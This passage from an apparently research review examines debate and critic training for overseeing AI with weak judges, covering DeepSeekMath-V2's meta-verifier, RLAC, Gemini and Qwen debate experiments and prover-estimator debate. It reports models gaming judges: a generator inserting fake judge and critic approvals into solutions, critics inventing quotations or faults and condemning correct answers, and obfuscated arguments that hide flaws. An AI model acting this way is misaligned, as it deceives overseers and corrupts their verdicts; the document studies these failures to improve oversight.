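The calculation so far assumes that the critic knows whether its objection is true. More often it will only suspect a fault. If it thinks there is a probability q that the output is wrong, objecting pays when

q > (hF − 0.2) / (hF − 0.2 + 0.4 − fF)

With a detector that flags 80% of false objections and 20% of true ones, a fine of 0.30 makes the critic object when it is more than about 11% sure. A fine of 0.44 raises the threshold to 33%, a fine of 1 to 75% and a fine of 1.5 to 91%. All four fines are within the permitted range, but the larger ones deter the critic from raising many suspicions worth raising.

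The best threshold for objecting depends on how the verdict is used. For a single decision, an objection helps if it is more likely to correct a wrong verdict than to make a correct one wrong. Objections add 40 points to the rejection rate of wrong outputs and 20 points to that of correct ones, so the critic should object when q is above one third. To maximise J, the threshold is only one ninth, because correct outputs are four times as common as wrong ones in the example, and wrongly rejecting one therefore lowers the acceptance rate of correct outputs by relatively little.

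OpenAI's later work on code review makes a similar distinction. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer for programmers that should make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another twenty minutes, the reviewer should comment when it is more than 37.5% sure the bug is real. The developers accepted that it would miss some bugs, because programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For the automated checks that train code-writing models, they prioritize catching mistakes and tolerate false alarms.

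This partly answers the question that McAleese and colleagues left open. A critic used in training can reasonably object more often than one that advises people. How much more often depends on the judge. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a generator trained too hard on such checks may become overly cautious or write stiffly.

### A detector that is itself a model

For a mathematical proof, the detector could be another model trained to check objections. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used one to train its verifier, the model that scores proofs. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close its score was to a mathematical expert's. It could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it had invented the problems it listed.

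The team asked experts to assess the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to reproduce those assessments. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The team then set the verifier's reward to the accuracy of its score multiplied by the quality of its analysis, so a verifier that gave the right score for invented reasons could receive little or no reward.

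The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. This is encouraging, but the meta-verifier both rewarded and measured the improvement, so part of the gain could come from analyses that scored higher without being better. Human experts found that the generator trained with this system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is some independent evidence that the whole system worked, but it doesn't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

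Checking a stated problem is easier than finding one, and the team later used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a problem. A proof received a low score only if enough of these analyses were upheld, and full marks only if none were. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. The procedure can still miss a flaw that the verifier never notices or that the meta-verifier consistently dismisses.

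This verifier also had an easier task than a critic in a debate. Its scoring reward was based on expert labels, so it had no incentive to underrate a correct proof. A critic rewarded with 1 − r would have that incentive, and only the meta-verifier would counteract it.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) ties the verifier's reward more closely to the truth. A model compares the errors the verifier claims with an expert's notes on the same proof, and the result is the reward. Claims about anything after the first fatal error don't count as false, presumably because later steps depend on a broken one. A verifier that has found the fatal error can therefore invent more errors later in the proof without lowering its reward.

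### Objections that an outside check can settle

The critic's reward of 1 − r causes trouble because the judge can be wrong about the objection. With a reliable check on each objection, the same kind of reward works well. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RLAC* with short biographies and computer programs. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong with the output, such as a date or an input the program will mishandle, and an outside validator checks it. If the fault is real, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are swapped.

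In the biography experiments, the validator compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. The generator and the critic started from the same Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. After training, 88.9% of the facts in eight-sentence biographies were correct, up from 65.3%. An existing method that checks every fact in every biography reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. A method that relied on a reward model's scores, with no checking, reached 72.3%.

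Accuracy dipped slightly at the start, to 64.1%, because the untrained critic tended to pick out minor or correct facts. The generator then earned its reward without having to fix its more obvious mistakes. Wu and colleagues say that training sped up once the critic improved.

When the researchers trained a smaller model with random rulings in place of the validator's, accuracy ended at 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. This is roughly what theory predicts for a J of zero.

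When the critic stayed fixed during training, the generator learned to avoid its objections. Accuracy reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with a trained critic, but the biographies contained about a fifth fewer facts. Late in training, about 81% of the facts that the fixed critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. Even the trained critic was therefore wrong more often than right, but this did little harm because the validator dismissed its false objections.

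The results for programs are similar, but the differences are smaller. The share of the fixed critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. On one standard benchmark, the generator improved from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one.

Wu and colleagues' method suits tasks where nobody can list every possible fault but each suspected fault is easy to check. A long proof may qualify if the critic can point to a single false step. A research plan usually doesn't, because nobody can look up whether an experiment has too few participants.

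The earlier critics' problem with trivial faults also returns with research plans. In *RLAC*, any confirmed fault earns the critic the full reward, which is reasonable for a biography, where every statement should be true. But almost every research plan has some real but minor weakness, so a critic could win every time by naming it, and the generator would get the same reward for good plans and bad ones. To prevent this, the validator would have to decide how much a fault matters, which again requires judgment.

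*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways to reward a critic when no outside check exists:

- A judge rates the critique alone on six criteria, including whether it is specific, important and faithful to the text.
- A judge that doesn't see the critique compares the original response with a revised one, and the critic earns 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse.
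- A judge sees everything and rates whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it.

The first method is the most vulnerable to invented faults, which can be specific and well explained. The second keeps the critic's rhetoric away from the judge, and the critic gets little reward for an invented fault unless acting on it happens to improve the response. But if the judge prefers longer text, the critic can get rewarded for asking for additions. The third lets the judge discount trivial complaints, but it again lets the critic argue its case to the judge.

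## Training generator and critic together against a weak judge

A critic rewarded with 1 − r can gain by attacking correct answers, but the generator may still learn from the verdicts if true objections sway the judge more than false ones. Both models change as they train, so a calculation with fixed rates can't determine how training will turn out. By October 2026, two teams had trained a generator and a critic against each other on mathematics problems and compared the generator's answers with a key the judge never saw. The critic kept the judge's verdicts useful in one experiment, but in the other it persuaded the judge to reject more and more correct answers.

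### Debaters with assigned answers

Two earlier experiments trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers. Radhakrishnan described one in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, and Arnesen, Rein and Michael described the other in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Both assigned the answers, so a debater had to defend the wrong one half of the time and couldn't learn to choose better answers. Both tested whether the judge would become more accurate as the debaters learned to win, and in the 2024 experiment it did.

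Arnesen and his co-authors also trained consultants for comparison, using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Over training, the debaters quoted more evidence from the text and the consultants quoted less. A trained consultant's second speech mostly repeated the quotations from its first. The consultants still became more persuasive, and the share of verdicts in their favour rose from 36% to 50%. The debaters' new habits carried over better than the consultants' to a GPT-4o judge that had not been trained for the task. An opponent therefore seems to change which kinds of persuasion work, as well as how persuasive a model becomes.

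### A Gemini generator and a smaller judge

Kenton and colleagues let the generator choose its own answer to test whether debate training produces better answers. In their August 2026 experiment, one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic. It had been trained on example responses but not yet with reinforcement learning. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

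For each problem, the training software picks one turn at random, such as the critique. It generates everything before that turn once, then samples several versions of the turn and continues from each one to a verdict. The critic therefore learns from comparisons of several critiques of the same solution, and the generator learns from comparisons of several solutions to the same problem.

The table shows the highest accuracy the generator reached on problems outside the training set.

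| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but concede this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Two points is also a small gain to measure with so few runs, and the debate runs differed in their word limits, with one using a different prompt.

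In practice, the gain from training with a critic could be larger, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training there. With more training, the generator trained on the judge alone lost accuracy, while the one trained with a critic stayed about as accurate.

The judge's reliability followed a similar pattern. Without a critic, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth (the MCC) fell steadily as the generator learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, but with a critic it stayed stable for much longer. A change in the share of correct answers can't explain the fall, although it also affects the MCC. If the judge kept accepting 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a drop in the generator's accuracy from 75% to 65% would raise the MCC from 0.46 to 0.49.

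Slower training may explain part of debate's stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two roles from destabilising each other, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. A generator that learns more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. However, accuracy under debate levelled off after about 40% of the training steps and stayed there, and delay alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak. Running the baseline at the lower learning rate would help separate the explanations.

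To check whether the models had stopped learning, the researchers paired generators with critics from slightly earlier or later in the same run. Against a fixed critic, later generators won more often until about 40% of the way through training. Against a fixed generator, later critics did better until about 25%. Win rates were fairly stable after those points, and there was no clear sign that the generator and critic were cycling through tactics and countermeasures.

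Two remedies without a critic did worse than the plain baseline. In one, the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one. The generator learned to exploit the judge faster, although the researchers had hoped the comparison would make a wrong solution easier to recognise. In the other, the generator had to write its solution as short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

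### What the models learned to write

Without a critic, the generator learned to include text in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The generator also asserted its answers with authority, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

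In one problem, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch, given only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The correct count is 704, which includes cases where the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch or receives it after typing some of the others. The generator assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. After its solution, it added remarks in the critic's name reporting no flaws and in the judge's name approving the logic. The real judge repeated the generator's argument and accepted 128.

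With a critic present, the generator did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. This happened whether the prompt told the critic to be an honest broker or to make the strongest case against the solution.

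In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. Its answer relied on a boundary case of a cubic equation. The critic objected that the equation has only one real solution in that case, so no such numbers exist. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer. In another debate, the generator correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic claimed its treatment of a special case was contradictory. The judge checked the case and accepted the answer. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the judge checked this well.

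### Word limits and the advantage of speaking second

These results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words on the critique. The critic could reason in private at any length, but it lost reward in proportion to the number of visible words over the limit. In preliminary runs with no limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that the generator's accuracy then collapsed.

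Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that wins nearly every time unless developers restrict the players. A developer could notice such a critic without an answer key. Even with limits, the researchers needed some trial and error to balance the game. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, although the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

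The 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Solutions to competition problems often fail because of a single wrong step, which a short critique can explain, but a critic of a research plan might need to explain several facts before the judge could see why a flaw matters.

Turn order also favours the critic, which reads the solution before looking for the most damaging reply, while the generator must write a solution that will withstand any critique. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues partly defend this imbalance, arguing that it forces the generator to make its first answer overwhelmingly convincing. They are less comfortable with the critic's use of capital letters and its demands that the judge rule against the solution.

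### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Letting the generator reply can offset the critic's advantage. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from this with their standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems on its own.

With the weakened judge, the rebuttal now helped. The judge's verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one critique, and most slowly when the generator could also reply. The generator's accuracy was lowest without a critic and highest with the rebuttal, when it nearly matched the accuracy reached with the standard judge and a single critique. The MCC declined at about the same rate in those two setups, although it started lower with the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that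 the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level.

Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations of their own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after reading one. Rebuttals may therefore be most useful when the judge can't detect a bluff by itself, even though they also give the generator another chance to persuade the judge.

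A further test prompted the generator to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning overrode the instruction with or without a critic, and peak accuracy was close to normal. In the baseline, the generator started ignoring the instruction after about 20% of the training steps, then began to exploit the judge.

The researchers also prompted the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors that the judge accepted. The verdicts became less reliable, but the generator improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic, so it can evidently learn from debates in which the critic often makes false claims. This is a mild test, however, because a model prompted to mislead is easier to retrain than one that has learned to deceive.

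### Training the critic on the right answers

The critic's reward levelled off early in debate training, which might mean the critic couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the generator and training only the critic, with access to the answer key. They rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly in one version, and for the judge reaching the right verdict in the other.

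The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on new problems, but it learned to convince the judge much more slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its initial verdict too rarely. If an honest critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 75% to 80%, for example, the critic gets only 0.05 more reward on average, and training needs many attempts to detect the difference.

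This critic also had a harder job than the one in the main experiment, since it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The slow progress therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary critic learns slowly. It does suggest that the critic's difficulty in passing its knowledge to the judge held debate back more than a lack of knowledge did.

### A critic that wins against correct answers

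In discussing related work, Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, in which training made judge hacking worse. The generator and critic both began as Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of school competition mathematics. In the longer of two protocols, the critic responded to the solution, the generator replied, and the critic responded again before the verdict.

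The generator's accuracy on held-out problems rose throughout training. With the Llama judge, debate did better than the judge alone but worse than the answer key. In the longer protocol, however, the verdicts worsened sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for example by calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In the longer protocol, it often agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer answer. When the Qwen model itself was the judge, the same drift was slower and less extreme. Debate had no clear advantage in accuracy with this judge, probably because the judge's verdicts were almost perfect at the start.

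The generator could keep improving as long as correct solutions received more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the critic has persuaded the judge to accept only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 35% of the time, but correct solutions still average 0.15 more reward.

Wells and colleagues treat the accuracy gains as an early sign of promise. They report results from a single random seed, spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts, and did not compare against a critic that stayed fixed. Their generator could write at most 768 tokens of private reasoning and 768 of visible solution, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within those limits.

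### Why the two experiments differ

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | The two hardest levels of MATH |
| Generator at the start | Solved a little under 66% | Had largely mastered the problems |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Visible critique | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens per turn |
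| Last turn | Critic, or generator with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, then fell | Rose |
| Errors that increased | False acceptances, without a critic | False rejections, with a critic |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models' starting ability. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn how to solve the problems and criticise solutions. This explanation fits the critic's incentives, since a larger share of its reward comes from false objections when most solutions are correct.

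Wells and colleagues instead attribute the judge hacking to the rules of the game, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, had no separate incentive to be honest and spoke last. The same was true of the Gemini critic in the protocol without a rebuttal, yet the judge's verdicts there remained much more reliable. These rules can therefore encourage judge hacking, but evidently don't always lead to it.

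The limit on critique length probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments' conclusions. A 768-token turn holds almost 600 English words, about four times the longest critique allowed in the Gemini experiment. Without a limit, the Gemini critic behaved much like the Qwen one. Both experiments found that a critic allowed to write long enough critiques learns to win by exploiting the judge, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest.

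The generator's accuracy then collapsed in the Gemini runs without a word limit but kept rising in the Qwen runs. The Gemini critic may have won so completely that correct solutions no longer had any advantage, or the Qwen training may have stopped too early to show a collapse. Running the Qwen experiment for longer, with and without a 100-word limit, would test both explanations.

Wells and colleagues propose either penalising the critic heavily when the generator shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. Simultaneous statements would remove the advantage of the last word, but the critic would still gain from every mistaken rejection. The researchers are unsure whether these changes would make the protocol robust or just make the next failure harder to see.

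### Selecting arguments instead of training models

Each training run tests only one set of rules and can be expensive. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead imitated training without changing any weights. They generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, for debates with a rebuttal, 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored every combination, and the researchers then increasingly favoured the solutions that scored well and the critiques that lowered the score.

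The method is called best-of-N. The researchers imagine drawing n solutions at random, with repetition allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of keeping the one at rank k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen with a single draw, 18% with ten draws and 33% with twenty. More draws therefore push the generator harder toward solutions the judge scores highly. The critic's choice works the same way with the ranking reversed. The researchers first calculate the critic's choice for each solution, then choose among the solutions by their scores after criticism.

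The main results come from debates between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged by Qwen3.6-35B. On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding an ordinary critique reversed both effects, making solutions less convincing to the judge but more often correct. A rebuttal raised accuracy further. Letting the generator use as much extra text for reasoning as the debate did not produce the same benefit.

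The pattern differed on the other tasks. On visual puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. On formal proofs, a critique countered the judge's mistakes, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and extra reasoning worked better than debate. All 28 problems were chosen because the generator solved them between 5% and 60% of the time. The general trends also appeared in a random set of 30 problems that the generator solved only some of the time.

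Choosing the critic's most damaging critiques made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on any task, and the apparent gain on programming problems with a rebuttal could have been chance. Arcadia Alignment cautions that the method can't detect small effects, because the results depend on fewer critiques as selection gets stronger. A follow-up analysis posted below the study found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the harshest critique usually added little. That would make sense if much of the error in the scores is random.

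The critic's selection can reward a critique that correctly rejects a program but supports the rejection with a false claim. In one example, a program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique tried small cases but found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique considered a centre with two neighbours, for which the formula gives six steps, and claimed that the true average was four. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but the true average is five: one step to reach the first neighbour and, on average, four more to reach the other. The judge answered with a single word, so it had no room to check the critique's number.

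These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who tried keeping the critic frozen while the generator trained. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse, so the researchers concluded that the two roles must train together. Selection among 50 solutions may be too weak a test to show why, because it can only choose from what the generator already writes, whereas many rounds of training can teach the generator new ways around a fixed critic. Wu and colleagues' biography generator, for example, learned to avoid a fixed critic's objections partly by stating fewer facts. An ordinary critic may be good enough early in training and fail later, but neither set of experiments has tested this directly.

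### What mathematics and code leave out

All three experiments used tasks with checkable answers. A judge may find it harder to separate persuasive writing from sound reasoning in a research plan. Kenton and colleagues consider transfer to such tasks the most critical open question.

Mathematics isn't easier for the judge in every respect, though. The judge in the Gemini experiment ruled only on the final answer, which could be right even if the critic exposed a faulty step. The judge might therefore still have to solve the problem to check the answer. A judge of written proofs could reject the solution as soon as it confirmed the faulty step, so debate might work better on proofs than on these problems, provided the judge can follow the disputed step.

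In the Gemini experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained generators on a fifth of the problems. The generator trained on the answer key earned much less reward on new problems than on its training problems, and this gap was smaller for the generator trained on the judge's verdicts. The researchers infer that ways of convincing a judge transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. This result is more worrying for tasks without an answer key, because a few tasks with an exploitable judge could teach the generator habits that it uses on many others.

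In most of the training runs, the judge was also related to the models it judged. In the Gemini experiment, models from the same family filled all three roles, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that people overseeing far more capable systems may fail in different ways. The Llama judge was an exception, and its verdicts deteriorated fastest. But it was also much weaker than the Qwen judge, so the comparison can't show whether an unrelated judge is easier or harder to fool.

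## How judge errors pass through long debates

Debaters may need many exchanges to locate a flaw in a long proof or a large program. As in the original debate proposal, they narrow their dispute until the judge has only one small claim to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The generator submits a large change to a program, and the critic objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The generator traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. The generator cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version and doesn't need to understand the whole program.

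### One claim decides the debate

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two ways of narrowing a long computation down to a single step for the judge to check. In the first, the generator states what the computation had produced by its midpoint, and the critic says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until one step remains. Twenty rounds are enough for a million steps. In the second, called cross-examination, the generator writes out every step at once and the critic points to one it considers wrong.

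Narrowing a debate to one step protects the verdict from random errors. Suppose a proof has 1,000 correct steps, and the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting any step it checks. If the judge checked every step, it would almost certainly reject at least one, and so reject the proof. After a debate it checks only one step, so it accepts the proof 99% of the time.

Narrowing the debate to a single step does harm when the judge's errors are consistent. Suppose the judge always wrongly rejects the same ten of the 1,000 steps. Its error rate is still 1%, but a critic that knows about those steps can point to one of them and win every time. A dishonest generator can also exploit the judge by building a wrong proof whose only false step is one the judge accepts. The other 999 steps can't correct the verdict, because the judge never looks at them.

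### A judge whose answers vary

People often answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol for a judge whose answers are random. They call it doubly efficient because an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the task, while the judge needs far less.

Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher's plan is to find the studies, leave out those with clear flaws, and analyse the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgment, so each such question has some probability that a person would answer yes. The debate goes through the plan one step at a time:

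1. The generator reports the probability of a yes, given the answers so far. For one study it might report 75%.
2. The two sides draw an answer with that probability. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is 0.75 or less, the recorded answer is yes. One honest random number is enough to make the result random, so neither side can rig the draw.
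3. The critic accepts the reported probability or challenges it. A challenge ends the debate.
4. After a challenge, the judge answers the disputed question many times. The generator wins if the share of yes answers is within a set tolerance of the probability it reported, and otherwise loses.
5. If the critic never makes a challenge, the last recorded answer decides the debate.

The protocol compares the verdict with what the full plan would return if people answered every question. If the full plan would return yes at least two thirds of the time, an honest generator wins at least 60% of debates, whatever the critic does. If it would return yes less than a third of the time, an honest critic keeps the generator from winning more than 40%. The signal gap J is therefore at least 0.2, and developers can widen it by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

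### How many answers the judge must give

Small inaccuracies in the reported probabilities could add up over a long task. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the task to be stable. Imagine replacing the judge with another whose chance of answering yes is slightly different on some questions. A task is K-Lipschitz if

change in the chance of a final yes < K × largest change in the chance of a yes on any single question

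If the result depends on one question that the judge answers once, K is about 1. A long chain of steps that must all pass is much less stable. If the judge passes each of 1,000 steps with probability 99.97%, the whole chain passes 74% of the time. If that probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, to 99.87%, the chain passes only 27% of the time, so K is at least 460.

The original paper sets the tolerance and the number of answers with a quantity d, equal to 150K and rounded up. For K = 1:

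- d = 150
- tolerance = 1 / (4d) = 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points
- number of answers = 192 × d² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

In the caffeine example, the generator would win the challenge only if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of 19.9 million answers were yes. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that any tolerance for noise leaves debaters some freedom in what they report.

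The figure of 19.9 million answers comes from a loose bound and from constants that Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to make the proof work, so it should not be taken as a practical recommendation. By the usual normal approximation, about two million answers would make the check equally reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the proof with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the constants in that version.

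The number of answers the judge must give grows with the square of K. It doesn't depend on the length of the task, so a plan with a billion steps needs no more answers than one with a thousand if K is the same. The chain of 1,000 steps, with a K of at least 460, would need more than four trillion answers. The protocol reduces the judge's work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, which rules out many arguments in which every step has to be correct.

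The debaters also need to know the judge well. At K = 1, the guarantee holds only if an honest generator can predict the judge's chance of saying yes to within about a twelfth of a percentage point at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems' ability, and they ask whether approximate knowledge of the judge would be enough.

The protocol reproduces what people would conclude after answering every question, including their shared mistakes. If 75% of people wrongly think a sound study is flawed, the honest generator has to report 75%. A generator that reported 0% because the study is sound would lose the challenge.

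Brown-Cohen and colleagues pose an open question about a judge that gives wrong answers on some subset of questions. In one version, the errors can fall anywhere as long as the subset is small. In another, the subset is random but the wrong answers can be anything. The first version is harder on an honest debater, since the errors could cover exactly the questions its case depends on.

### Flaws that neither side can find

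Doubly-efficient debate also requires the generator to write out an argument so complete that a person with enough time could check every step. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why each piece of code works. Debaters could avoid that work by filling in details only where they disagree, but this allows what Barnes called "obfuscated arguments" in 2020.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest generator claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. It challenges one range, the generator splits it into smaller ranges, and they repeat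 this until the judge checks a single number. Unless the critic is extremely lucky, that number isn't a factor, and the generator wins.

A judge can correctly rule that the last claim in a debate is true and still reach the wrong verdict on the original question. Even a perfect judge can't prevent this if the critic never brings it the false claim. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem, called obfuscation, has arisen naturally in experiments.

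### Probabilities instead of accusations

In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, the critic no longer needs to find the flaw. The generator, now called the prover, still splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, now called the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. The prover gains reward in proportion to the estimator's error if it names the right direction, and loses reward in the same proportion if it names the wrong one.

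Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the case where it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Hiding the flaw therefore gains the prover nothing on average. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, the same move gains 0.1 every time. The estimator only has to be accurate about how often such subclaims are false.

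In most rounds nobody knows whether a subclaim is true, so the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability with the one implied by its estimates for the next set of subclaims. It uses the judge's answer only in the last round. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover that loses early to a lying estimator can win back more than it lost.

This protocol has its own stability condition. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A claim is ρ-stable if its own answer then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are arranged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies always removes the majority and changes the conclusion, although each favourable study has only a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. For an argument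 in which ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because if each has a 10% chance of error, the errors can be arranged so that exactly one subclaim fails every time.

The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover can win if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable. An honest estimator can withstand a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable. When a correct answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. Developers would therefore get more false rejections in exchange for protection against obfuscation.

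The honest prover's guaranteed payoff may be too small to train with. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is now the number of levels of subclaims. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, while the last round alone can be worth up to 1. A difference that small would be very hard to learn from noisy rewards, though an honest prover may do better in practice. The estimator's work also grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so the prover can offer only a few at a time.

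The proof for prover-estimator debate assumes that the judge's last answer is correct. If the judge is consistently wrong about some kind of final claim, the prover gains by predicting the mistake, and does so in the round with the largest rewards. The protocol deals with flaws that the debaters can't find, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

### A trial with small models

Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game in *When Debate Fails* (2026), an AAAI symposium paper. The prover and the estimator both started as a Llama model with one billion parameters. They debated answers to reading questions about long passages. A larger model, either gpt-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims several times and ruled by majority. The researchers trained the estimator to match its probabilities to those rulings, and the prover on its reward from the debates.

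Neither model clearly learned its role. Guan and Hou compare the theory's assumptions with what happened:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are accurate on average | They fluctuated without consistent improvement |
| The prover's subclaims support its claim in a stable way | They drifted away from the claim |
| Each side adapts well to the other | The prover barely changed, and its average reward stayed near or below zero |
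| The judge rules reliably on the final claim | Rewards were only weakly related to correctness |

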